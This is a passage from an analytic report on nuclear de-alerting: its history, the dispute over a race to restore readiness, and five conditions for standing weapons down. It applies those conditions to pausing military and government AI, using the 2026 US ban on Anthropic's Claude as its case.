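3. They negotiate which weapons to de-alert first, with a timetable and rules for inspection.
4. They de-alert those weapons but keep enough others on alert to guarantee retaliation.
5. They negotiate a treaty that lowers the readiness of all their long-range forces.

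Until the last phase, the presidents would act by executive order, which avoids the delay of getting a treaty approved. For the first reduction, Kristensen and McKinzie suggested taking two-thirds of the Minuteman missiles and all of Russia's ageing SS-19s off alert and putting their warheads in monitored central storage. By their count, this would cut American weapons on alert from 446 to 185 and Russian ones from 159 to 127. The American cut is 261 missiles, which is closer to three-fifths of the 450 then deployed. The weapons still on alert would carry 660 American warheads, down from 921, and 700 Russian warheads, down from 893.

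The first cut would have fallen mainly on the United States because it had many more missiles on alert, most with only one warhead. An attacker has to target each missile, however many warheads it carries, so Russia would have needed an estimated 943 warheads to attack the American forces, while the United States would have needed only 516 to attack Russia's. The cut would have narrowed this gap, but it would not have given either president more time, because the deadline for using vulnerable missiles stays the same as long as some of them can launch on warning. At this point the two countries would have gained experience with inspections, and they would have gained decision time only when the remaining missiles came off alert.

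In 2015 a Global Zero commission proposed a faster schedule. The United States and Russia would drop launch on warning from their strategies immediately, take 20 per cent of their forces off alert within a year and stand down the rest within ten years. A later agreement would commit every nuclear-armed country to keeping its weapons off high alert. This schedule deals with the decision problem better than the 2012 plan because it changes strategy first, and that change applies to the missiles still on alert. The commission's chairman, James Cartwright, had run Strategic Command from 2004 to 2007, when his job included defending the alert posture.

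The ten years ended in 2025. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that about 1,940 warheads were on alert worldwide in 2012, and SIPRI's estimate for January 2026 was higher. The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, but they are no evidence of a stand-down.

Blair wrote Global Zero's alternative to the Trump administration's nuclear policy in 2018. The plan would put American submarines on modified alert, so that a launch would take 24 to 72 hours instead of minutes. It would take the Minuteman missiles off alert and then eliminate them over ten years. These are the American weapons most exposed to a first strike, so eliminating them would remove the main pressure to use weapons before losing them. The deployed force would consist of five new submarines, with 40 bombers in reserve. The country would then depend heavily on those submarines staying hidden and on being able to communicate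 with them after an attack, so Blair also called for stronger command networks.

### What governments did

The biggest nuclear stand-down took only a few days. On 27 September 1991, as the Soviet Union began to break up, President George H. W. Bush ordered all US strategic bombers off alert. For decades, some had been kept ready to take off within minutes. Crews unloaded the bombers' weapons and stored them. Bush also ended the alert for 450 Minuteman II missiles and for the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines, all of which were due for elimination under START I. About a week later, Mikhail Gorbachev responded by ordering more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines deactivated. He also promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness and confined rail-based missiles to their bases.

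Both leaders also withdrew thousands of shorter-range weapons from their forces. Bush chose not to negotiate over them first, arguing that long talks would only keep the weapons in service. The example supports the view that governments can de-alert through unilateral announcements, though the circumstances were unusually favourable. The Cold War was ending, and an attempted coup in Moscow that August had made both governments anxious about who controlled Soviet weapons.

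NATO lengthened the readiness time of its nuclear-capable fighter aircraft from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. The US Air Force took the B-1B bomber out of the nuclear war plan in 1997 but kept a plan to bring it back within six months.

A better-known agreement added no time. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. American missiles now point at open ocean, which would help if one were launched by accident. But crews can undo the change in moments, and Blair and colleagues reported that a Russian missile fired without a programmed target would switch back to its wartime target. Strategic Command accepted the measure because it had "no deterrent or war fighting impact", a phrase that Kristensen and McKinzie quote.

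In 1991 the United States took its bombers off alert, but the other long-range weapons it took off alert were ones it had already decided to scrap. J. D. Crouch, a senior Pentagon official, later said that de-alerting usually applied to weapons already due to be scrapped. The newer silo missiles stayed on alert, so the measures of the 1990s reduced the number of weapons that could be launched by mistake without giving leaders more time to avoid one.

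In a speech in October 2007, Barack Obama said he would work with Russia to take both countries' ballistic missiles off hair-trigger alert. The pledge appeared on the White House website in early 2009 and disappeared a few months later. In April 2010 his administration's Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, kept nearly all the silo missiles on alert and the bombers off it. The review argued that an adversary might attack before the United States had finished re-alerting.

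The review did accept the goal of giving the president more time. It proposed continuing to aim missiles at the ocean, investing in command and control, and studying new ways of basing land missiles to make them harder to destroy. Brown and Lewis thought these steps "may make a small difference at the margins". Mobile missiles would have helped most, by making the land force able to survive an attack, but Brown and Lewis doubted the Air Force could afford them.

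The presidential guidance of June 2013 took a procedural approach, aiming to reduce the role of launch under attack. It was similar to what Brown and Lewis wanted but much more limited, because it did not direct the forces to prepare to retaliate days after an attack. Launch under attack was still an option for the president ten years later, when Falcone and colleagues made their case.

### The United Nations resolution

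Governments without nuclear weapons have pressed for more de-alerting. In October 2007 New Zealand, with Chile, Nigeria, Sweden and Switzerland, introduced a UN resolution on the subject. The version the General Assembly adopted in 2008, *Decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons systems*, calls for practical steps towards removing all nuclear weapons from high alert. Resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

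The first committee vote, in 2007, was 124 to 3, with 34 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against, China abstained and Russia did not vote, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN c'tee: Remove nuclear weapons from high alert*. Britain already largely followed the policy it voted against, having put its submarines on several days' notice. Its disarmament ambassador, John Duncan, said that Britain had already done a lot of de-alerting and that the number of weapons mattered more than their readiness.

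In 2009 the Obama administration asked the sponsors to postpone the resolution. Kristensen, in *Obama Asks UN De-Alerting Resolution to Wait*, thought the administration wanted to avoid voting against something Obama had promised to support, shortly before a Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. The resolution returned in 2010 and then every two years, and the UN General Assembly adopted it for the seventh time on 5 December 2018. On that schedule it would have come up again in 2024, but Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) does not list it among that year's drafts.

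Japan sponsors a broader disarmament resolution with a milder request than New Zealand's. The request in the 2025 text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), is for nuclear weapons to stay at "the lowest possible alert levels". This wording is weaker because a government that keeps hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes can always argue that no lower level is possible. The General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 147 votes to 5, with 26 abstentions, but the count is a poor measure of support for de-alerting because the resolution also covers nuclear testing, North Korea and many other subjects. Japan's 2026 resolution passed on 3 December by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan.

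## Why de-alerting is disputed: the race to restore readiness

Nuclear-armed governments usually defend high alert by arguing that de-alerting could lead to a race to re-alert in a crisis. One country might start putting its missiles back on alert, perhaps only as a precaution. Its rival, finding out late and fearing an attack, would hurry to do the same. Both governments would know that whoever finished first could destroy the other's missiles while they were still disabled. Obama's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review gave this re-alerting race as the reason for keeping the silo missiles on alert.

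Kristensen and McKinzie reviewed two decades of studies and found that the race to restore readiness was the most common argument against de-alerting. They also found that almost no public studies had analysed how such a crisis would unfold, and that any other analyses were secret. Nobody has seen two de-alerted nuclear forces race each other. The public debate therefore rests on reasoning, simple models and historical analogy.

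### A worked example

Suppose two countries, Red and Blue, each have ten missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile, and no other nuclear weapons. All the missiles are off alert, and crews need 24 hours to restore them to alert. According to Blair in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, most of the US force would take about that long after simple measures such as pinning safety switches. Each country needs six hours to notice that the other has begun restoring its missiles.

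| Hour | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts restoring its missiles | Has noticed nothing |
| 6 | Has 18 hours of work left | Notices, and starts at once |
| 24 | Can launch | Has six hours of work left |
| 30 | Can launch | Can launch |

From hour 24 to hour 30, Blue can fire and Red cannot. Two quantities describe Red's position:

head start = detection delay + (Red's restoration time − Blue's restoration time)

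warning time = Blue's restoration time − detection delay

Here Blue's head start is six hours and Red has 18 hours of warning. If Red's crews needed 36 hours, the head start would grow to 18 hours. Slowing both countries equally gives Red more warning but does not shorten Blue's head start, which depends on how quickly Red notices and how the time its crews need compares with Blue's.

Kristensen and McKinzie calculated the result of an attack between two forces of this size. Blue fires two missiles, which puts two warheads on each of Red's silos and leaves each Red missile a 5 per cent chance of surviving. The chance of destroying all ten Red missiles is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, and Blue still has 80 warheads left to threaten Red's cities. Red can make the same calculation at hour 6. It expects to lose the race, so it has a motive to stop Blue's crews before hour 24, with conventional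 bombs or with any missiles it has secretly kept ready. Blue can foresee such an attack, which gives it another reason to hurry.

Kristensen and McKinzie draw the opposite conclusion from these numbers. They think no attacker could accept a 40 per cent chance that at least one Red missile survives, because its ten warheads could destroy ten cities. Their argument is weaker when Red's missiles are off alert, because a surviving missile can't be launched until hour 30, and Blue has the time and the warheads to attack every silo again. If the second attack had the same odds and was independent of the first, the chance of any Red missile surviving both would be about 2.5 per cent. In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a critique from the Livermore weapons laboratory, Bailey and Barish (1998) argued more generally that an enemy could destroy unready survivors in a second strike.

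Crews would probably restore the missiles one by one, which increases the danger. At one missile every 2.4 hours, Blue would have the two it needs for the attack before hour 5, more than an hour before Red noticed anything. The time to restore the first few missiles can therefore matter more than the time to restore them all. The first few missiles matter less if each carries one warhead, because a country then has to ready many more missiles than it hopes to destroy.

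If each country also has two submarines hidden at sea, each carrying 40 warheads, Blue's head start gains it almost nothing. The submarines are off alert too, and their crews also need 24 hours. Blue still finishes first and can still destroy Red's silos, but it cannot find Red's submarines. Their crews finish at hour 30, or a day later if the attack disrupts their orders, and can then retaliate with up to 80 warheads.

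The submarines also let Red spend the 18 hours after hour 6 asking Blue what is going on, without bombing any crews. Blue also had less reason to begin. Kristensen and McKinzie stress that this works even if the submarines are not on alert. But the submarines must be at sea before the crisis starts, since a submarine in port is an easy target, and they must be able to receive an order after an attack.

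### Two kinds of risk

Most participants in this debate accept that either a false alarm or a crisis could start a war. They disagree about which danger to reduce at the expense of the other. Ford (2010), a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, names the two dangers in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*.

Type A risk, or "advertence", is that a leader deliberately uses nuclear weapons because waiting looks worse. Ford's example is Japan's 1941 attack on the US fleet. Japanese leaders understood the danger of provoking a much stronger country, but thought the alternative was certain defeat by economic strangulation. Type B risk, or "inadvertence", covers false alarms, accidents and loss of control.

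People who worry most about Type B often draw on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some organizations will have serious accidents however careful their staff are, because their parts interact in ways nobody can fully predict and their schedules leave no time to improvise. Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear command and concluded that extra safeguards can add to the complexity that causes accidents. On that view, better sensors will not remove the danger of launch on warning, and the remedy is to allow more time.

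Both advocates and opponents of de-alerting want leaders to have more time. Advocates mean the minutes between an alarm and the first explosion, while opponents mean the days or weeks of a crisis before a leader has to do something that looks like preparing to attack. If missiles need a day to restore, a cautious leader may feel obliged to start restoring them early. Ford said the two sides "are really just talking about different relevant time horizons" in a talk on the paper, *Nuclear "De-Alerting" and Effective Decision Time* (Ford, 2010).

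In October 1973, for instance, the United States raised its nuclear alert to warn Moscow against intervening in the Arab-Israeli war. Ford argues that a country with some weapons always ready needs to change its alert level only when it wants to send such a signal. A country with no weapons ready might have to raise its alert level for its own safety, and its rival could not easily tell whether it was sending a signal or protecting itself.

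The race to restore readiness is usually compared to mobilization in 1914. Germany's war plan required it to mobilize and win early victories before Russia's larger, slower army was ready, so for any power, deciding to mobilize was close to deciding to go to war. The comparison fits Red and Blue if they have no submarines, but much less well if they do, because no European army in 1914 had a hidden reserve that could devastate the enemy after losing the opening campaign.

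Ford proposes keeping the ability to launch on warning but giving leaders less reason to use it. He would strengthen command networks so that a president could wait out an attack, and build missile defences that might stop a few missiles launched by mistake. Most advocates of de-alerting also want stronger command networks. Missile defence is harder to reconcile with de-alerting, because a defence that can stop a few accidental launches might also stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, which would make it more valuable to win the race to restore readiness. In *One Hundred Nuclear Wars*, Blair, Esin and colleagues (2011) simulated exchanges between de-alerted US and Russian forces and found that enough weapons would survive to deter an attack, provided that both countries limited their interceptors.

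### Objections that depend on survivable forces

Some critics argue that high alert gives a president more time. *Bad Idea*, published in 2017 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, points out that trained missile crews need a known, very short time to launch, so the president knows exactly how long he can deliberate. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, told Congress in 2012 that the land-based missile gives a president the most time "because it is prompt". The argument holds if he has to launch before the attack lands, because a faster launch leaves him more time to think. If enough weapons can survive the attack, he has no such deadline, and a missile that can launch in two minutes gives him no advantage in deciding.

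CSIS also objects that de-alerting would make the American force easier to destroy. An attacker now has to hit 400 missiles scattered across several states, but would need far fewer weapons if the warheads were stored at three bases. *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* (Deaile and Mauroni, 2015), an article in War on the Rocks, estimated that an attack on the dispersed force would take more than 500 weapons. The force then had 450 silos and 45 launch control centres. Deaile and Mauroni both worked at a US Air Force research centre.

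This is a strong objection to central storage, but it does not apply to pinned safety switches, because the missiles and warheads stay in their silos and an attacker still has to hit each silo. Because of the danger, Blair proposed an intermediate stage in which half of the Minuteman silos would hold warheads and the other half unarmed missiles, and submarines would carry their warheads and missiles in separate tubes. Ford criticizes Blair's reserve force because submarines would have to return to port for their warheads, but that criticism applies only to Blair's later stage, with depots on land.

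Relying mainly on submarines has its own risk. The Defense Science Board (1998), which advises the Pentagon, agreed that submarines were the most survivable American weapons. But there were few of them, and an adversary might find a way to sink them one at a time without being identified. Deaile and Mauroni add that someone may learn to detect submarines at sea. Both possibilities are plausible over several decades, and both are good reasons to keep more than one kind of weapon. They are weaker reasons to keep silo missiles on alert, because an attacker has to use warheads on a silo whether or not its missile is ready to launch.

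Kristensen and McKinzie also estimated what would happen if every US and Russian weapon were off alert and one country launched a complete surprise attack. About 88 American warheads, or 37 Russian ones, would probably survive in silos. They calculated that 37 warheads used against American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties, and concluded that launching the surprise attack would be suicide. As with Red and Blue, the surviving silo missiles would still have to be made ready to launch, possibly under further attack, so submarines at sea support the conclusion much more strongly than the silos do.

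The advocates' most direct reply to the race argument is that today's forces would race too. In a crisis the United States would send more submarines to sea and load and disperse its bombers, and Russia could move its mobile missiles into the forests. Each side could mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. Kristensen and McKinzie call the standard objection a "straw man" for ignoring this, and Blair writes that the present forces are "prone to break-neck re-alerting". US forces made many of these preparations during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

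Alert forces do not prevent a race, but the claim that today's race is just as destabilizing as a race to restore readiness goes too far. A country that loses today's race can still launch hundreds of missiles before they are hit, while a fully de-alerted country with no secure reserve could lose its entire arsenal. However, the country with alert forces is protected by launch on warning, which also makes a false alarm so dangerous. Submarines at sea provide similar protection without relying on launch on warning.

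### Objections that depend on verification

The Pentagon formally rejected de-alerting before Congress in April 1999. Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, testified that many of the proposed measures were impossible to verify and that the verifiable ones, such as removing warheads, would be highly destabilizing in a crisis.

According to Ford, if each country can see the other's forces clearly, it will quickly learn that the other has begun returning missiles to alert, and may start doing the same. If it can't see them clearly, it will suspect the other of cheating and be tempted to cheat too. Ford thinks the worst case is one in which both countries secretly keep some missiles on alert and each believes the other has none. One might then attack, expecting no retaliation, and the other would retaliate immediately.

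The Red and Blue example suggests that some of these dangers are worse than others. Faster detection may start the race sooner, but it reduces Blue's head start and gives Red longer to negotiate. If Red noticed after one hour, Blue would lead by one hour and Red would have 23 hours of warning. Slower detection is more dangerous, and no detection is the most dangerous. Ford's argument therefore supports agreeing in advance on how a country may restore its weapons, but it gives little reason to make restoration harder to see.

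Bailey and Barish doubted that inspection could work at all. Inspectors could not prove that a rival had no uncounted spare warheads, and crews might open a blocked silo with explosives. In a crisis, the host government might treat foreign inspectors as enemy agents and restrict them, which would further alarm the inspectors' government. Deaile and Mauroni called verification impossible because no country would admit inspectors to launch centres or submarines. They are probably right about submarines at sea, but the claim is too sweeping for silos, since Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missile bases for years under the START treaties.

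The danger of cheating depends on what a few hidden weapons could do. Kristensen and McKinzie think it very unlikely that a country could secretly restore enough missiles to disarm another. That is reasonable while the targets are hundreds of silos and submarines at sea. Measures that store all warheads in a few depots are the easiest to check, but an undetected violation would do the most damage under them, because Blair warned that a handful of weapons might then be enough to disarm the other side. He would accept depots only with an exact count of every warhead, the participation of the other main nuclear powers, and strict rules for re-alerting.

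Kristensen and McKinzie write that a race that takes three months is "much preferable" to one that takes three hours. With a six-hour detection delay, a three-month restoration leaves nearly all of the three months for diplomacy, while a three-hour restoration would be over before the other country noticed. The comparison is persuasive about warning time, but restoration that takes months usually means storing warheads away from missiles, so it depends more heavily on accurate counts and well-protected storage.

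Equal restoration times are also hard to arrange. The United States relies more on submarines and Russia more on land-based missiles, so the same measure can delay one country much longer than the other. Ford cites a Russian view, recorded at a 2009 seminar, that achieving equal times while applying controls was "an almost insoluble task". Equality matters less if both countries have weapons that can survive an attack, because the slower country could still retaliate.

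The Defense Science Board objected on political grounds. It found it odd that people worried about Russia's warning system wanted the United States to de-alert first instead of helping Russia improve that system. Blair answered that American restraint would ease Russia's fear of a surprise attack and could make its commanders less hasty. That is plausible but hard to test. The board was willing to consider mutual measures if negotiators could show that they improved stability.

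Bailey and Barish also feared that an American president might not restore the weapons at all, because doing so would look provocative. This fear and their warning about a race could both come true if one country rushed to restore its weapons while the other held back, which would be the most dangerous combination. Otherwise the two concerns conflict, since leaders cannot both rush and hold back.

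### Five conditions for de-alerting

The arguments on both sides suggest five conditions under which de-alerting makes sense. No single author proposed this list, though Karas did something similar for Sandia in 2001. He judged measures by whether they were verifiable, affordable, equally quick for both sides to reverse, safe for the forces' survival and compatible with the START negotiations, and found it very hard to identify any that passed. The five conditions below leave out cost and diplomacy. None of them applies only to missiles, so they can also be used to test proposals to pause or slow AI systems.

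1. **A resting state.** The system can do nothing and still keep most of its value to its owner. Otherwise the owner pays for every hour of delay and will want to end it.
2. **Countable units.** There are separate objects, such as missiles or warheads, that others can identify and count. If a rival could have many more than it has declared, taking the declared ones off alert proves little.
3. **A known restoration time.** Each side knows roughly how long the other needs to restore its first dangerous weapons, as well as the whole force. The times should be similar, or the slower side will feel pressure to start early.
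4. **Restoration that others can see.** The detection delay has to be much shorter than the restoration time. In the example, 18 of the 24 hours were left for talking, but a delay of 24 hours would have left none.
5. **A reserve that makes waiting tolerable.** Something must keep protecting the owner while the rest of the system is out of action. For nuclear powers this is usually a submarine at sea that can retaliate later.

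The reserve matters most because it can partly make up for weaknesses in the others. Britain's submarines are at several days' notice to fire, which no outsider can verify. But Britain does not need to know when a rival begins re-alerting, as long as the British submarine on patrol stays hidden. A country with all its weapons in one depot would not be as secure, however thorough the inspections were.

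The United States and Russia meet the first condition and largely meet the fifth because they keep submarines at sea. They can count each other's silos, but the New START inspections that helped them count the warheads inside stopped in March 2020 and never resumed. Whether they meet the third and fourth depends on which de-alerting measure they choose, and the measures that are quickest to undo are mostly the hardest to see.

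## Where AI runs continuously and what stopping it costs

The first two of the five conditions for de-alerting are that a system keeps most of its value while idle and that others can count its units. Missiles in silos meet both, but much of the AI that companies, intelligence agencies and armed forces now use does not easily meet either, because it is one step in a process that repeats all day and produces output other people use in their work.

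### An automated decision chain

An automated decision chain starts with data from sensors, customers or files. A model interprets the data, a recommendation or an action follows, and the result becomes part of the data for the next round. The US military has a similar scheme for connecting its sensors, commanders and weapons, whose stages are "sense, make sense, act". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) places AI mainly in the middle stage, where it organizes and analyses incoming information so that a commander can decide sooner.

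An army could supply spare parts for its trucks this way. The trucks report their mileage and faults, a model predicts which parts will fail, and software orders replacements. Later reports show which parts did fail, and the model uses those reports in its next predictions.

If this chain has a human checkpoint, the software cannot place an order until a supply clerk approves it. The clerk might instead watch the orders go out and cancel any that look wrong, which *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls supervised autonomy. Under what the paper calls full autonomy, the software runs unsupervised for a time, and the clerk at most reads the records later.

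The speed of the chain depends on four quantities:

time per round = collection + interpretation + approval + action

Software can often do its part in seconds, so human approval tends to be the slowest step. A clerk who spends two minutes on each order can approve 30 an hour. If the model recommends 1,000 orders an hour, the army needs 34 clerks working at once to prevent a backlog. Alternatively, it could have clerks check only a sample, or drop the approval step.

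In a launch on warning, the incoming missile's flight time sets the deadline. Most automated chains have no such deadline. An order for truck parts, for example, can usually wait an hour. The owner chooses the pace, often to get more work done or to keep up with a rival, and could choose a slower one if it were willing to accept the delay.

### Continuous use in 2026

Companies often build AI models into other software through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model may answer single questions or work as an agent, using tools to carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. The product's customers may not know which model it uses.

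A dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, exposed some of this dependence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, many of them alarmed, after the government moved to ban its products. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures count worried customers, so they are a minimum for the number of businesses affected and give little indication of how much work the models did.

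US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, an intelligence official describes a shared picture for military operators that combines dozens, "if not thousands", of data sources and updates every 15 minutes. According to the official, only analysts and other specialists received such imagery ten years ago, so more people now depend on it. The official did not specify how much of the work AI does, but Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, credited AI with speeding up intelligence enough to allow missions that would have been impossible a few years ago.

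The armed forces have larger plans. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, published an AI strategy in a memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another, Enterprise Agents, covers office work. A third, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models.

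Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law, and ordered a budget review for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. "Speed wins", he wrote, and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

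Three million people are supposed to have access, but actual use is probably much lower. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts this as the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, which is a reason to be cautious about its targets. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), officials gave mixed accounts of GenAI.mil. One refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once. Another complained of having no API access and no way to build agents, although a military team had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them in July.

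AI was already part of combat operations by then. Anthropic's products were in use in US operations in Iran in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

### How the cost of a stop adds up

Taking every Minuteman missile off alert for a day would cost the United States little of its deterrent. An AI service that stops for a day loses that day's work, less whatever people can do without it:

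cost of a stop = days stopped × (daily value with AI − daily value without it) + cost of restarting or replacing it

Suppose an insurer's AI settles 1,000 claims a day, work that 50 clerks used to do at 20 claims each. If all 50 still work for the insurer in other jobs, they can settle the claims during a one-day stop, and the insurer loses only a day of their other work. If only ten remain, they settle 200 claims and 800 wait. When the AI restarts, it must also settle each day's new claims, so with 10 per cent spare capacity it works through 100 old claims a day and takes eight days to clear the backlog. If nobody remembers the old procedure, all 1,000 claims wait and the backlog takes ten days to clear.

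The same stop therefore becomes more disruptive as an organization loses the staff and habits it had before. One official Vincent interviewed could already do in 20 minutes, with a personal Claude subscription at home, what took four hours on government systems. At that rate, an hour's work with the tool would take 12 hours without it. This is one person's estimate, presumably for tasks that suit AI well, and it isn't a sound basis for estimating the effect on a whole department.

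How much warning people get also matters. Unlike a technical failure, a planned pause gives people time to finish urgent work and arrange a substitute. In 2026 a single US government order imposed an immediate stop on most civilian agencies and a gradual one on the Pentagon.

### The order to stop using Claude

Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* says those agencies got extra time because the technology was already embedded in military platforms. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain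 risk, a label Congress created to keep hostile suppliers out of sensitive military systems.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. That same day, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI. On 2 March, three days after the order to stop, the health department asked its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

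Anthropic sued on 9 March. According to FedScoop, by late March it knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its products, and ten more that had contracts or used its tools through other companies. Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban on 26 March, and GSA restored the models. Agencies that had cut off access at once and later restored it went without the models for about four weeks. Trade associations for government contractors told the court of frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray". They had an interest in the outcome, but the claim is plausible for firms that had built Claude into their products. An office that only used Claude to draft documents could switch to another chatbot.

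The Pentagon took much longer. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military departments 180 days to remove the products and applied the ban to contractors' defence work. CBS News reports that only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical activities. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes a forecast of "a flurry of waiver requests". Davies told officials to begin with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. That suggests Anthropic's products were in those systems, but does not show what they did there.

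Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August and Davies's 180-day deadline on 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found that Davies issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which left out the words about an unacceptable risk and moved her deadline to 29 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 20 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline.

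The courts have disagreed about whether the ban was legal. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a separate designation, made under a 2018 procurement security law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). That decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Civilian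 agencies could still buy Claude, which was offered at $1 per user until the end of October (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026).

### What replacement involved

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI agreed to supply its own models for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Deploying them took longer. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving off the products in use in Iran. Before the military uses a new Claude model, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test its security and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. A replacement would presumably need similar checks.

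Finding every use of Anthropic's technology was a separate task. Breaking Defense explains that software firms subcontract to one another, so users may not know that an application relies on Anthropic. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to search all their systems and report by 1 August.

By September, Michael called the transition "great". Personnel using Maven, a military data and targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had switched months earlier. He claimed they liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's AI and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, faster than both. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told an interviewer that the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to make the switch sound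 easy, since Michael had written the memo that justified the ban and Palantir sells Maven.

Even if they were right, the military never went without AI. It kept Claude running until other models could take over, so its experience shows how hard it is to replace one supplier. A pause on every company's models would leave no model to switch to. Michael himself thought relying on a single model had been a mistake.

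Paperwork took up part of the eight months, so the removal was also technically easier than that length of time suggests. The April memo restarted the 180-day period, and the Air Force did not issue its own removal order until 21 May.

Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) points out that Hegseth never explained why a supply-chain risk could stay on classified networks for six more months. One possible reason is that stopping at once would have been worse than the risk of continuing. Lin's ruling offers another, that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. Michael was still negotiating with the company on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated it a risk, and wrote that the two sides were "very close". If Lin is right, the Pentagon saw little risk in keeping Claude for six months, and the phase-out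 is weak evidence of how harmful an immediate stop would have been. The appeals court majority, however, found the Pentagon's fear reasonable.

### When delay does the harm

In some kinds of defence, waiting for a person's approval can cause the loss that the system is meant to prevent. Suppose 20 attacking drones appear three kilometres away, flying at 50 metres a second, so that they arrive in 60 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the defenders can fire at only six of them. Software that fires every two seconds could fire at all 20 in 40 seconds.

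With the same figures, if the officer spends ten seconds approving an attack on the whole swarm, 50 seconds remain, enough for 25 shots. There isn't time to approve each shot, but approving the group once takes little of the time available. Approval would take longer if an airliner were among the targets, because the officer would have to distinguish it from the swarm. Time is similarly limited in ballistic missile defence, where an interceptor launched too late can't reach its target.

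Computer attacks can spread even faster. If malicious software doubles the number of infected machines every minute, one infected computer becomes 1,024 in the ten minutes it takes to reach a manager. A program that disconnects the first machine without human approval will sometimes be wrong, but then one employee loses perhaps an hour's work. Automatic action makes most sense when delay does serious harm and a mistake is easy to undo, unlike a mistaken shot at an aircraft.

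Slower defensive work also suffers from interruptions. If a pause keeps defenders from finding a flaw for a week, an attacker who already knows about it has another week to exploit it. In April 2026 Anthropic began supplying a new model, Mythos, to organizations that defend important software. The court record cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, started using Mythos that month while other parts of the department were removing Claude.

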